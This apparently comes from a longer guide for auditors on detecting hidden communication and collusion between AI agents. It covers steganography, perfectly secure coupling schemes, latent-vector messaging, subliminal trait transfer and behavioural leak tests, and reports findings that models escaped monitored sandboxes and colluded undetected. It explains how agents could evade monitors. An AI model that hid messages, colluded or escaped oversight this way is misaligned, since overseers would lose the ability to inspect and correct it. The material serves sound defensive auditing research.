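An agent can hide a message in text by using characters that people can't see, or through the choice and order of the words. A short program can find the invisible characters exactly. To find a message hidden in the wording, a detector has to compare the text with what the agent would normally write. Some hiding schemes leave no difference to find, whether the message is in text, images or audio.

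### Hidden characters

A computer stores each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1072, so a program that reads the numbers can tell them apart. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar ways to hide messages, using extra spaces, fonts, a mixture of British and American spellings, or zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. An auditor can list the characters, spacing and spellings an agent has a reason to use, and have a program report anything else.

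Some of these reports will be false alarms, because Persian text and many emoji need zero-width characters, and a Russian name may contain Cyrillic letters. But a single Cyrillic letter inside an English word is hard to explain.

Copying and pasting a text or converting the document to another format can destroy these signals, so the auditor should check exactly what the receiving agent got, as with recordings.

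### Unusual word choices

An agent can also hide bits by swapping synonyms or rephrasing sentences. In newer methods, a language model writes the whole text. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A hiding scheme uses the secret message to influence the pick.

Suppose an agent's model normally writes "big" 75% of the time and "large" 25% of the time. If hidden bits choose between the two words directly, each will appear about half the time. In 100 uses, an auditor would expect about 25 cases of "large", give or take 4, so 50 would be very suspicious. The auditor can only notice this by knowing how often the model normally uses each word, since another model might well use them equally often.

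Perplexity extends this comparison to a whole text. It measures how surprising a language model finds the text, and for T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p_t]

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For the choice between "big" and "large", normal use gives a perplexity of 1.75, and the 50–50 split raises it to 2.31. A low value can also be suspicious, since a scheme that always wrote "big" would score 1.33.

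Perplexity is a weak test for short hidden messages. If hiding 2 bits makes two words in a 200-token text half as likely, the perplexity rises by only 0.7%, much less than an unusual topic would raise it. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model trained to hide data can also encode large amounts of it while its perplexity stays within the range that ordinary further training produces.

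### Trained detectors and AI judges

Trained detectors learn from examples of texts with and without hidden messages. The survey by Yan and colleagues covers 60 of them, which their designers mostly tested on film reviews, Twitter posts and news articles. Usually, the texts without messages are real sentences from these collections, and a language model writes the texts with messages by continuing the openings of those sentences. A detector could score well just by recognising machine-written text, which would be useless on a platform where agents write everything. An auditor can avoid this by training the detector with innocent examples that the same model wrote from similar prompts.

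Claims that a hiding method is undetectable may also be unreliable. The five detectors researchers most often use to test new methods date from 2019 and 2020, so a method may have evaded them only because they were weak.

An AI judge is a language model that reads a message and decides whether it looks suspicious. The survey lists only five detectors suited to large language models. One project gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and had it classify a new sentence. Another trained open models on labelled texts, and a third added a database of common-sense facts to help the model notice illogical statements in social media posts. A judge can also use context that a statistical test ignores, such as whether a remark is relevant to the agent's task.

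However, using a judge means assuming that a hidden message will make the text look odd. Anwar and colleagues point out that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal, and that odd text can be a harmless result of training. Their example is the strange word choices in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could have been either a code or a quirk. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should run it on many innocent messages from the same agents to measure how often it raises false alarms.

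### A scheme that no test can detect

Suppose now that a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large". The sender wants to transmit one message bit, and both agents share a secret key bit chosen by a fair coin toss. The sender combines the two bits using exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. It writes "big" for 0 and "large" for 1.

| Message bit | Key bit | Combined bit | Word |
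|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | big |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | large |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | large |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | big |

The receiver sees the word, works out the combined bit and uses the key bit to recover the message. A monitor without the key learns nothing. Whichever message the sender chose, the key bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so

P(big) = ½ P(message is 0) + ½ P(message is 1) = ½

This is exactly how often the model writes "big" when it has nothing to hide. Cachin's measure, the relative entropy between innocent covers and carriers, is therefore

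D = ½ log₂(½ / ½) + ½ log₂(½ / ½) = 0

When D is zero, no detector can do better than guessing (see the first section). More computing power or a better AI judge won't help. More messages won't help either, provided that the agents use a fresh key bit for each one. If they reused a key bit, comparing two words would reveal whether the two message bits were the same, and a monitor might notice a pattern.

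The same argument applies to images and audio. The two equally likely options could be shades in a generated image or sample values in synthetic speech.

### Uneven choices and minimum entropy coupling

Most choices are not evenly balanced. If the model writes "big" 75% of the time, using the combined bit directly to choose the word makes "big" appear only 50% of the time, and D rises to 0.19 bits. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues showed how to avoid this in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022). A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose row and column totals match two given distributions. Here the rows are the values of the combined bit and the columns are the model's words.

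| Combined bit | big | large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

If the combined bit is 0, the sender writes "big". If it is 1, the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between "big" and "large". The text then contains "big" exactly 75% of the time, and D is zero again. The receiver learns less from each word than before. If it sees "large", it knows the bit was 1, but if it sees "big", the probability that the bit was 0 is only two-thirds. On average the receiver gains 0.31 bits per choice, so it has to combine the evidence from several words.

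Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a hiding scheme of this kind is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling, and that the coupling with the lowest entropy transmits the most information. The table above has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 1.81 bits for a table in which the word doesn't depend on the bit. Finding the lowest-entropy table is very hard when there are many options, but fast methods come within one bit of the minimum.

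The researchers tested the approach on a language model (GPT-2), a speech generator (WaveRNN) and an image generator (Image Transformer), sending random 80-bit strings. For all three models, the estimated relative entropy was no larger than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, while for three earlier methods it was many orders of magnitude higher. At the settings used, the receiver misread fewer than one bit in a million. According to University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, the method also fitted up to 40% more hidden data into the same material than earlier methods did.

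Speech had the least room per token, at 0.35 bits, but it has so many tokens that the total is still large. At 24,000 samples a second, 30 seconds of speech could hold at most about 252,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. (The paper gives a figure of 225 kilobytes, which should probably be kilobits.)

These models are small and old, and the slowest version of the method took about ten times as long as running the model itself. An auditor shouldn't count on this slowness for protection, because *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a method that also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but needs less computation.

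### Security with a short key

Perfect security requires as many random key bits as message bits, so two agents would need a large stock of key material to exchange a long message. In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a weaker definition that allows a short key. A scheme is computationally secure if every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time satisfies

|P(alarm given a carrier) − P(alarm given an innocent cover)| < ε(λ)

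Here λ is the security parameter, which usually corresponds to the key length. The number ε(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ as λ grows. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ.

In practice, software stretches the short key into a long string of bits that look random. D may then be above zero, because a monitor with unlimited time could try every key and see whether one produced a readable message. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that no other method can tell the stretched key from true randomness much faster. If so, the scheme is as hard for an auditor to detect as a perfectly secure one.

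### What the agents need, and where an auditor can act

The proofs apply only under certain conditions, and each gives the auditor something to investigate other than the message itself.

The agents must share a key that the monitor doesn't have. An auditor can search their prompts, memories and files for this key, and check whether they had an unmonitored chance to exchange it. Clearing the agents' memories between tasks makes a key harder to keep. As with private codes, a key that two copies of a model derive from shared instructions gives little protection from an auditor who runs the same model. But an auditor can't rule out hidden messages even if two agents have never communicated in private. Motwani and colleagues note that computationally secure schemes can use public keys, which agents can exchange openly.

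The sender and receiver must also know the exact probability of every option. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume anyone can measure the plausibility of every possible text so precisely. However, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives a perfectly secure method that doesn't need the exact probabilities for simpler sources, in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. The paper also shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable.

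With language models, the two agents usually need the same model, prompt and settings. Yan and colleagues' survey lists several ways this can go wrong:

- Models that run on a provider's servers don't always give the same probabilities for the same prompt.
- The receiver's software may split the text into different tokens from the ones the sender chose.
- If the agents change the prompt, they have to tell each other, which creates another message for the auditor to find.

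A company can make it harder for colluding agents to hide messages by keeping prompts private and withholding token probabilities. It should also record which model and prompt each agent was supposed to use. The proof only guarantees that text with a hidden message matches the output of the model that produced it, so text from a model or prompt other than the recorded one may still stand out.

Real software may not be as secure as the proof implies, either. In current experiments, the text often breaks off once the hidden message is complete, which looks unnatural. Computers also store probabilities with limited precision, and Tailor and colleagues cite work on detecting the traces this leaves in supposedly secure text.

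The carrier must also arrive undamaged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume a monitor that reads messages but never changes them. If the monitor replaces one word, the receiver calculates the wrong probabilities for the words that follow and may lose the rest of the message. Paraphrasing the text or compressing a recording can have the same effect, though some hiding methods can tolerate changes. A later section covers these defences.

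Finally, the agents need a way to carry out the scheme. Motwani and colleagues list the abilities that perfect security requires, including storing the key, working out the model's token probabilities and calculating a coupling. An agent that writes through an ordinary interface doesn't control the random choice of each token, so it would probably need extra software, perhaps with a second model that it runs itself. The auditor can look for that software in the agent's files and tool logs. The University of Oxford similarly warned human users that a steganography app found on their phone could expose them.

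A company that runs the model can also have a trusted program generate and record the random numbers used for each pick. As with generated images, an auditor can rerun the model with those numbers and compare the result with the original text. This can expose even a perfectly secure scheme, because the auditor checks how the text was produced as well as the text itself. It won't expose a signal that the agent chose in its own reasoning, such as a decision to write "large".

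### Coordination through true and readable statements

Agents may not need to hide anything in the text to collude. Suppose the purchasing agent truthfully tells the sales agent that the factory will run out of parts on Friday. The sales agent can infer that the manufacturer would accept a higher price. A steganography detector would find nothing, because the sentence contains no hidden message.

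In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues studied whether colluding agents could find each other in a public chat. They put three to seven agents on a simulated engineering project and secretly told two of them to identify a partner. Some models did this much more often than chance, through conversation that fitted the project and contained no hidden message.

AI monitors were poor at spotting these agents. In the runs where the agents had no advice on how to find each other, nine versions of a monitor reached an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 17% to 45% of the successful pairs. When told what to look for, they caught 27% to 54%. The monitors that read the complete conversation afterwards also missed most of the pairs.

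Kaushik and colleagues explain the problem with two thresholds. A partner acts when the evidence in a message reaches a level θ_C, and a monitor punishes when it reaches θ_D. A message with evidence E allows the agents to coordinate without punishment if

θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

In a related game, AI observers could fine a player for proposing collusion. In their written reasoning, the observers identified vague proposals as collusion in 81% to 99% of cases, but they fined these less than direct proposals, often because the player could deny the meaning. This suggests that an auditor should ask a judge how likely collusion is separately from asking whether the evidence justifies a penalty. The auditor can then set a low threshold for investigating and a higher one for punishment.

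Colluding agents can also mislead agents outside their group using only true statements. In *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), accurate social media posts led agents to false conclusions about 74% of the time on average across eight proprietary models and 71% across six open-weight ones. The rate ranged from 92% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42% for the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku. AI judges that reviewed the misled agents' reports accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time.

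Checking whether each post is true would not have exposed the deception. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the conclusions of several independent models and tracing each claimed cause back to the evidence for it, but did not test these defences. Models that see the same selection of posts may all make the same mistake. A better test would be to give at least one model all the available evidence and check whether it reaches a different conclusion.

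## Examining messages that no person can read

Instead of words, some agents openly exchange latent representations, which are a model's internal lists of numbers. This isn't steganography in itself, but a latent message could contain the purchasing agent's price ceiling as well as its parts list, and a person looking at the numbers wouldn't recognise either.

### Why developers use latent messages

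When an agent sends text, its model has to produce the message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process every token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen works on latent communication, lists this computation as one reason for agents to communicate without text. Text also leaves out much of what the sender computed, such as the probabilities of the words it didn't pick, and ordinary prose includes politeness, hedging and vague references that don't help with the task.

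A latent message isn't always faster. According to Liu, it saves time only if

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

Here t_saved is the time the agents would have spent writing and processing text, S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms are the times it takes to set up the transfer, convert the numbers for the receiver and insert them. A 2-megabyte message takes about 0.17 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, but 1.7 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

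The methods in the survey differ mainly in what they send. CIPHER, an early method, sends an average of the embeddings of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Embeddings are the numbers that represent words at a model's input. Other methods send hidden states, which are the outputs of a model's intermediate layers. The largest messages contain a key-value cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text, which lets the receiver continue as if it had processed that text itself. Most of these methods require the sender and receiver to be the same model.

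Researchers are still adding new methods. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to pass messages between models that write by repeatedly revising a whole draft. Despite the title, the developers send these messages openly, as compressed internal states.

### How Vision Wormhole works

Models from different developers encode information in incompatible ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, found a way around this for vision-language models, which already accept long lists of numbers as input because that is how a picture reaches the part of the model that handles language. They first described the system in February 2026. Suppose one agent plans a solution and another, running a different model, criticises the plan:

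1. The planner's model processes the task. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and it repeats this many times (1,024 in training). The resulting sequence of hidden states takes the place of written reasoning.
2. An encoder made for the planner's model compresses the sequence into 1,026 vectors (lists of numbers) with 512 numbers each.
3. A formula converts each vector u into a shared code by calculating uW + b, where W is a fixed grid of 512 by 512 weights and b is a fixed vector.
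4. A similar formula converts the shared code into the version that suits the critic's model. A decoder then turns it into vectors like those the critic's model normally gets from a picture.
5. The software adds these vectors to the ones for a fixed dummy image, and the critic's model processes them along with its own instructions.

Only the last agent in the team writes its answer in words.

To train each encoder and decoder, the researchers gave a model a passage as text and recorded its hidden state and its probabilities for the next word. They then adjusted the encoder and decoder until the same model produced nearly the same results when the content arrived through its image input. To fit the conversion formulas, they ran the same passages through every model. Connecting ten models directly would take 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With the shared code, it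 takes ten encoder-decoder pairs and 18 formulas.

The researchers tested six teams built from four small models on nine sets of questions about mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On average, teams using the link were 6.0 percentage points more accurate than the same teams using text, and worked 1.69 times as fast. They were faster in 47 of the 54 combinations of team and question set, and both faster and more accurate in 36. But when the researchers trained the encoders and decoders on 90 texts instead of 3,000, a team of Gemma and Qwen models was less accurate than with text on six of the nine sets. The researchers measured speed and accuracy, and did not test whether agents could use the link to collude.

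In *Latent-Lens*, Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026) at Microsoft built a link that carries messages of 1,728 numbers each from a model that can process pictures to one that handles only text. The pair answered 81.0% of questions about computer-drawn scenes correctly, compared with 58.3% when they used text, and the response time fell from 2.1 seconds to 0.8. Part of the accuracy gap arose because the text messages were only about two tokens long. Asking the sender for a sentence or two of relevant detail raised the text score to 69.5%. Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that their messages are harder to inspect and audit than text.

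### Why collusion is harder to observe

People know roughly what a purchase order looks like, so they may notice an odd phrase in one. Nobody knows even roughly what 525,312 numbers from Vision Wormhole should look like, but software may be able to learn it. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained a network to rebuild Vision Wormhole messages from a dictionary of 4,096 patterns, of which it used only 50. Any two sets of questions shared about 91% of the patterns that appeared in either.

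Messages this regular would make a good baseline for a detector, because an unusual one should stand out. However, Wu and Zhu warn that the low count may partly result from how they trained the network. They studied only one pair of models and did not try to detect hidden content. A sender that kept to the usual patterns might escape such a detector, just as text with a hidden message can have a normal perplexity.

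An auditor also can't easily separate what the task needs from anything extra. In a text message, a sentence about the price ceiling is separate from the list of parts, but each number in a latent message can contribute to many meanings at once, so the auditor can't point to the part about the price. This difference between text and latent messages matters most when the secret is openly worded, because a signal hidden in the choice between "big" and "large" doesn't occupy a separate sentence in text either.

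An auditor may know that a message helps the receiver without knowing which part of it helps. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, swapped latent messages between unrelated problems. On one set of mathematics problems, latent messages raised the score of agents using Qwen3-4B by 15 points, and messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points. An auditor can use swaps like these to detect a message's effect without reading it, as the next section explains.

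The meaning of a latent message depends on the model that receives it. The same vector may represent a price to one model and nothing in particular to another, so a monitor that runs a different model can't read the message directly. Vision Wormhole's shared code reduces this problem, because a company could train an encoder and decoder for its monitor's model and connect the monitor like any other agent. But the monitor's model might ignore a small difference that the receiver's model responds to, so a copy of the receiver's model would be a better monitor.

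The company will often have that copy. Liu points out that latent links require access to the internals of both models, which an agent using a commercial model through an ordinary interface doesn't have. An agent that can run an openly available model on its own computer could still produce latent messages and send them as raw bytes, which A2A allows. An auditor who finds unexplained blocks of numbers should therefore check whether the agent has been running another model.

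### How much room a latent message has

A latent message is usually much larger than a text message. The table compares raw sizes, assuming 17 bits per text token and 32 bits per number unless otherwise noted.

| Message | Contents | Raw size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 200 tokens | 3,400 |
| Latent-Lens | 1,728 numbers | 55,296 |
| One hidden state of a typical large model | 4,096 numbers | 131,072 |
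| Vision Wormhole, compressed by Wu and Zhu | 4,104 positions in the dictionary and 4,104 values, at 16 bits each | 131,328 |
| Vision Wormhole | 525,312 numbers | 16,809,984 |

By this measure, a Vision Wormhole message is nearly 5,000 times as large as the text. Its usable capacity may be smaller than its raw size, because the sender may be unable to control many of the 16.8 million bits, and the receiver may be unable to read them reliably.

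Wu and Zhu's compression shows that ordinary messages need only a small part of the space they take up. It made them 128 times smaller, and the average score on seven sets of questions barely changed, from 49.85% to 49.77%. Scores on individual sets moved by up to 3.7 points in either direction, and each result comes from a single run. Much of the saving may be possible because only a few vectors carry most of the meaning. According to Wu and Zhu, those are 18 of the 1,026 vectors in the version they tested, and sending only those 18 at 16 bits per number would take about as much space as their compressed messages.

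This doesn't mean that colluding agents are limited to the compressed size. The compression shows how much space honest messages use, and a sender might hide data in the space they leave empty. Whether that works depends on how much noise there is between the sender and the receiver. If a sender varies a number with average power S (the average square of the change), and random noise with a bell-curve distribution has power N, the number can carry at most

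C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits. Suppose the hidden signal has only a hundredth of the power of the noise. Each number can then carry about 0.007 bits. If the sender could vary all 525,312 numbers independently and the receiver could read them all, the message could hide about 3,800 bits. If only the numbers in the 18 main vectors had any effect on the receiver, it could hide about 66.

These are upper limits for an invented noise level, not measurements of Vision Wormhole. An agent also doesn't choose the numbers individually, because its model's computation and the encoder produce them. An auditor can find a minimum for the real capacity by testing with random bits, as with any other channel. The extra capacity would matter most for bulk data theft, since the 2-bit price signal also fits in a text message.

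### Traits that pass through ordinary-looking data

A message can have an effect that people cannot detect by reading it, even when it contains only ordinary characters. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can pick up traits from training data that appears unrelated to those traits. *Nature* published the research in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

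The researchers took a "teacher" model with a particular trait, such as a strong preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a "student" model on what remained. The student also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers want, could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the trained network from which developers make more specialised versions. For example, a teacher based on GPT-4.1 could influence a student based on the same model. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism is still unclear, and many of the traits tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

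Subliminal learning changes the student through training and requires no intent from either model, so it differs from secret collusion. It matters to an auditor when a company trains one agent on another's output, because reading the training data would not reveal that the trained agent was acquiring a trait from the other. It is unknown whether a willingness to collude could spread this way.

Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, compared number sequences with ordinary prose. They used instructions to give the teacher a trait, and then scored each piece of its output by how much more likely the instructions had made it:

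score = (1/n) Σ [ln P(token given the instructions) − ln P(token without them)]

The sum runs over the n tokens in the output. A token with a probability of 2% given the instructions and 1% without them adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. Students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring number sequences picked up the trait more strongly than students trained on a random selection. Training on the 10,000 lowest-scoring sequences had almost no effect for most of the animals tested. An auditor could use this score to find and remove the most influential training data, but would need the teacher's model and a good guess at the trait.

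A second score measured how closely a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, matched a pattern associated with the trait. This score predicted the influence of prose but not of number sequences. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that a careful reader could in principle find the signal in the prose, but that people may be unable to detect the signal in the number sequences.

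The number sequences, which were the hardest signals for people to detect, also transferred less well between models than prose did. Prose passed traits from Qwen 2.5 7B to the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, and from a Gemma model to an OLMo model made by a different developer. Number sequences did not pass traits between the two Qwen models, even when the researchers selected the highest-scoring ones.

If this pattern holds generally, using agents from different developers would block some of the signals that are hardest for auditors to find. A general pattern would also fit the results of the guessing game with ten images, where copies of one model decoded each other's messages far better than different models did. But the evidence is thin, because the test with numbers covered only two models from one family. Shah and colleagues treat it as a null result, since transfer between those two models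 might be impossible with any number sequences. They also cite research in which number sequences did pass traits between different models, so a shared base model may not always be necessary.

### Making latent messages easier to check

An auditor can give a latent message to a copy of the receiver's model and ask it to describe the message in words. The description should reveal the main content, such as whether the message contains a parts list. It is weaker evidence that the message contains nothing else, because it can omit a faint signal that would still affect a decision. A better test for a hidden price ceiling is to ask the copy which of the four ranges the ceiling is in, and check over many messages whether it does better than chance. An auditor can also train a probe, a simple classifier covered in a later section, to answer the same question.

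A company can also require the sender to supply a readable copy with each latent message. Liu recommends this where auditing is essential, and recommends using cryptography to link the text to the numbers so that nobody can later replace either one. The link proves that the two belong together, but not that the text describes everything in the numbers. Liu cites research in which checks of the text alone missed tampering with a key-value cache, and notes that a correctly signed message can still be harmful.

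Readable copies also use up much of the time that latent messages save. In the Latent-Lens timing test, the sender took 1.5 seconds to write a 50-token description, while the whole latent exchange took 0.8 seconds. Doing both in sequence would take 2.3 seconds, slightly longer than using text alone. The sender could write the copy afterwards, but then a monitor could not use it to stop the receiver from acting.

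The auditor can check whether a readable copy is enough for the task by running the receiver again with only the text. If the receiver does equally well, the company can remove the latent channel. The latent message could still have been collusive, because a hidden price ceiling need not affect how well the receiver does its official task. Worse results with the text don't prove collusion, because the latent message may contain legitimate detail that is hard to put into words.

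The check also needs many runs. With 300 separate runs of each version and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points. The auditor could easily miss a gap of 6 points, which is Vision Wormhole's average gain. Using the same questions for both versions should make the comparison more precise.

Readable copies are useful only if models put what matters into words, and this is becoming less reliable even for agents that use text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make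 monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports some of AISI's findings. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

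In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

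Although these tests didn't involve collusion or latent messages, they suggest that a model could work out what to send without writing down its reasons. A readable copy might then leave out those reasons, even if it was otherwise accurate.

Restricting who can use latent links doesn't depend on the agents' descriptions. Liu advises treating a latent link between organisations as untrusted, and prefers text wherever people need to check messages. The manufacturer could let its own picture-reading model send latent messages to its purchasing agent, but require text between the purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent. The purchasing agent could still hide a signal in the text, but the text would have less room for one, and the auditor could apply the tests from earlier sections.

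Links inside a company need limits too. If an agent that holds customer records has a latent link to an agent that writes to outsiders, an auditor will struggle to confirm that the records stayed inside the company. The company should give the second agent only the fields it needs, in a readable format. It should also store exact copies of any latent messages it allows, which would take about 147 gigabytes for 70,000 Vision Wormhole messages. Wu and Zhu's compression would reduce this to about 1.1 gigabytes, but it could also erase a hidden signal that the receiver had read, just as storing recordings as MP3s can.

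## Testing whether messages change what the agents do

An agent that receives a message with hidden information can act on information it was not supposed to have. An auditor can measure this without decoding the message, by comparing the receiver's actions with the secret the sender was supposed to keep. This method can expose even a perfectly secure hiding scheme, because it doesn't depend on the message looking unusual. It works only if the receiver uses the information while the auditor is watching.

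### Counting how often the action fits the secret

Suppose the auditor runs 160 practice negotiations and, for each one, picks at random which of four ranges the purchasing agent's price ceiling falls in. After each negotiation, the auditor notes which range best fits the sales agent's quote. If the sales agent had no information about the ceiling, its quotes would match the actual range in about a quarter of the negotiations, or 40, but they match in 60.

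With n rounds and a probability p of a match in each, the number of matches has a standard deviation of

√[n p (1 − p)] = √(160 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 5.477

The sales agent's 60 matches are therefore about 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce 60 or more matches about 3 times in 10,000. The leak is small, about 0.055 bits of mutual information per round if the wrong quotes are spread evenly over the other ranges.

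The auditor should choose the alarm threshold before running the test. With a threshold of 54 matches, the test would wrongly flag an innocent pair less than 1% of the time and would catch a pair with a true match rate of 37.5% about 86% of the time. Raising the threshold to 59 cuts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but the test then catches only about 60% of such pairs. If the match rate exceeds chance by half as much, the test needs roughly four times as many rounds.

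In real negotiations, 40 matches may be the wrong baseline. Suppose the ceiling falls in one range 80 times, in another 40 times, and in each of the other two 20 times. If the sales agent knows the market and spreads its quotes in the same proportions, it would match the ceiling about 55 times without learning anything from the messages, so 60 matches would not be unusual.

A permutation test corrects for this. The auditor leaves the quotes in place, shuffles the ceilings among the rounds, counts the matches and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of shuffles that produce at least as many matches as the real data is an estimate of how often chance alone would produce such a result. The test assumes that the rounds are interchangeable. If ceilings and quotes both rise with inflation over a year, the auditor should shuffle ceilings only among rounds from the same week.

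These tests require a trusted record of the secret behind each message, because messages that look as expected can still leak it. Pandey and colleagues describe two senders that handle every task correctly and produce identical patterns of messages and actions, though only one reveals a private yes-or-no fact. An auditor who knew the fact behind a single message could tell the two senders apart 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The manufacturer in the example has such a record because it sets the ceiling and sees the quotes, but the operator of a trading platform usually doesn't.

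### Finding the source of the information

A high match count shows that the sales agent's quotes are related to the ceiling, but not how the information reached the agent. To find out, the auditor can change one thing at a time and run the test again.

| Change | If the matches fall to chance | If the matches continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a message written for a different ceiling | The message carried the information | The information arrived by another route |
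| Replace the message with a standard version | The signal was in the colours, wording or another optional feature | The signal is in the order figures or outside the message |
| Withhold the image but keep the text | The receiver needs the image | The text is enough, or the signal is elsewhere |
| Remove the receiver's history | The receiver relies on a stored code or earlier messages | The receiver doesn't need its history |

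Swapping messages gives the clearest evidence, because the quotes may follow the replacement message. Suppose the auditor runs another 160 rounds, each time delivering a chart made for a different range. If 58 quotes suit the range the chart was made for and only 34 suit the actual ceiling, the chart is influencing the quotes. If the agents use a fresh key for each message, the receiver may be unable to decode a replacement chart, and the quotes will then follow neither range. The drop in matches would still show that the original charts mattered. The replacement charts should contain the same order figures as the originals, since the sales agent has a legitimate reason to change its price for a larger order.

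If the agents split a signal between image and text, the receiver needs both, so withholding only the image can mislead the auditor. Testing the receiver with the image alone, the text alone, both and neither would reveal a split signal. Replacing a message or removing the history can also make an agent worse at its ordinary work, so the auditor should check that the sales agent still produces sensible quotes.

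These comparisons need more rounds than the original test. The auditor needs about 210 rounds of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a match rate of 37.5% from one of 25% at the usual 5% significance level.

The manufacturer can't rerun the supplier's agent whenever it likes, but it controls what its own agent sends. During real negotiations, it could have a trusted program redraw a randomly chosen half of the charts in standard colours. If the supplier's quotes fit the ceiling more closely when the original charts are sent, the charts' optional features are leaking information.

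### Comparing the receiver with a monitor

The decision-theoretic definition of steganography turns this idea into a measurement. As mentioned in the first section, Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with a similar monitor that doesn't know the hidden code. The auditor chooses a task with a known correct answer, such as naming the range of the price ceiling, and a way to score it. Write U for the best average score an agent can reach. The message's usable information for that agent is

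I = U(with the message) − U(without the message)

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(monitor)

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's usefulness that the monitor can't access. Suppose both agents name the right range 25% of the time without the message. With it, the sales agent is right 37.5% of the time and the monitor 27.5%. The message raises the sales agent's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and the monitor's by 2.5, so the gap is 10 points and the normalised gap is 10/12.5, or 0.8.

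The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not its length. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides a negotiation. Behavioural tests are therefore well suited to short, damaging signals, which are hard to stop by limiting capacity, but they won't detect even a long hidden message if it doesn't affect the task.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models' written reasoning, with the same model as sender and receiver. In the simplest experiment, they gave one copy of Qwen2.5-14B its own reasoning and a second copy of the model the same reasoning with some words in cipher. As the share of words in cipher increased from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

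In another experiment, researchers trained models to track a coin through a series of flips using codewords. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West".

| Receiver's codewords | Monitor's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
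| Same model in both roles | Same model in both roles | About 0 |

The monitor lacked two codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gap was much smaller in the third. A monitor given part of a code may be able to work out much of the rest. Giving the monitor more time to reason also reduced the gap, and it worked out the codewords' meanings more often.

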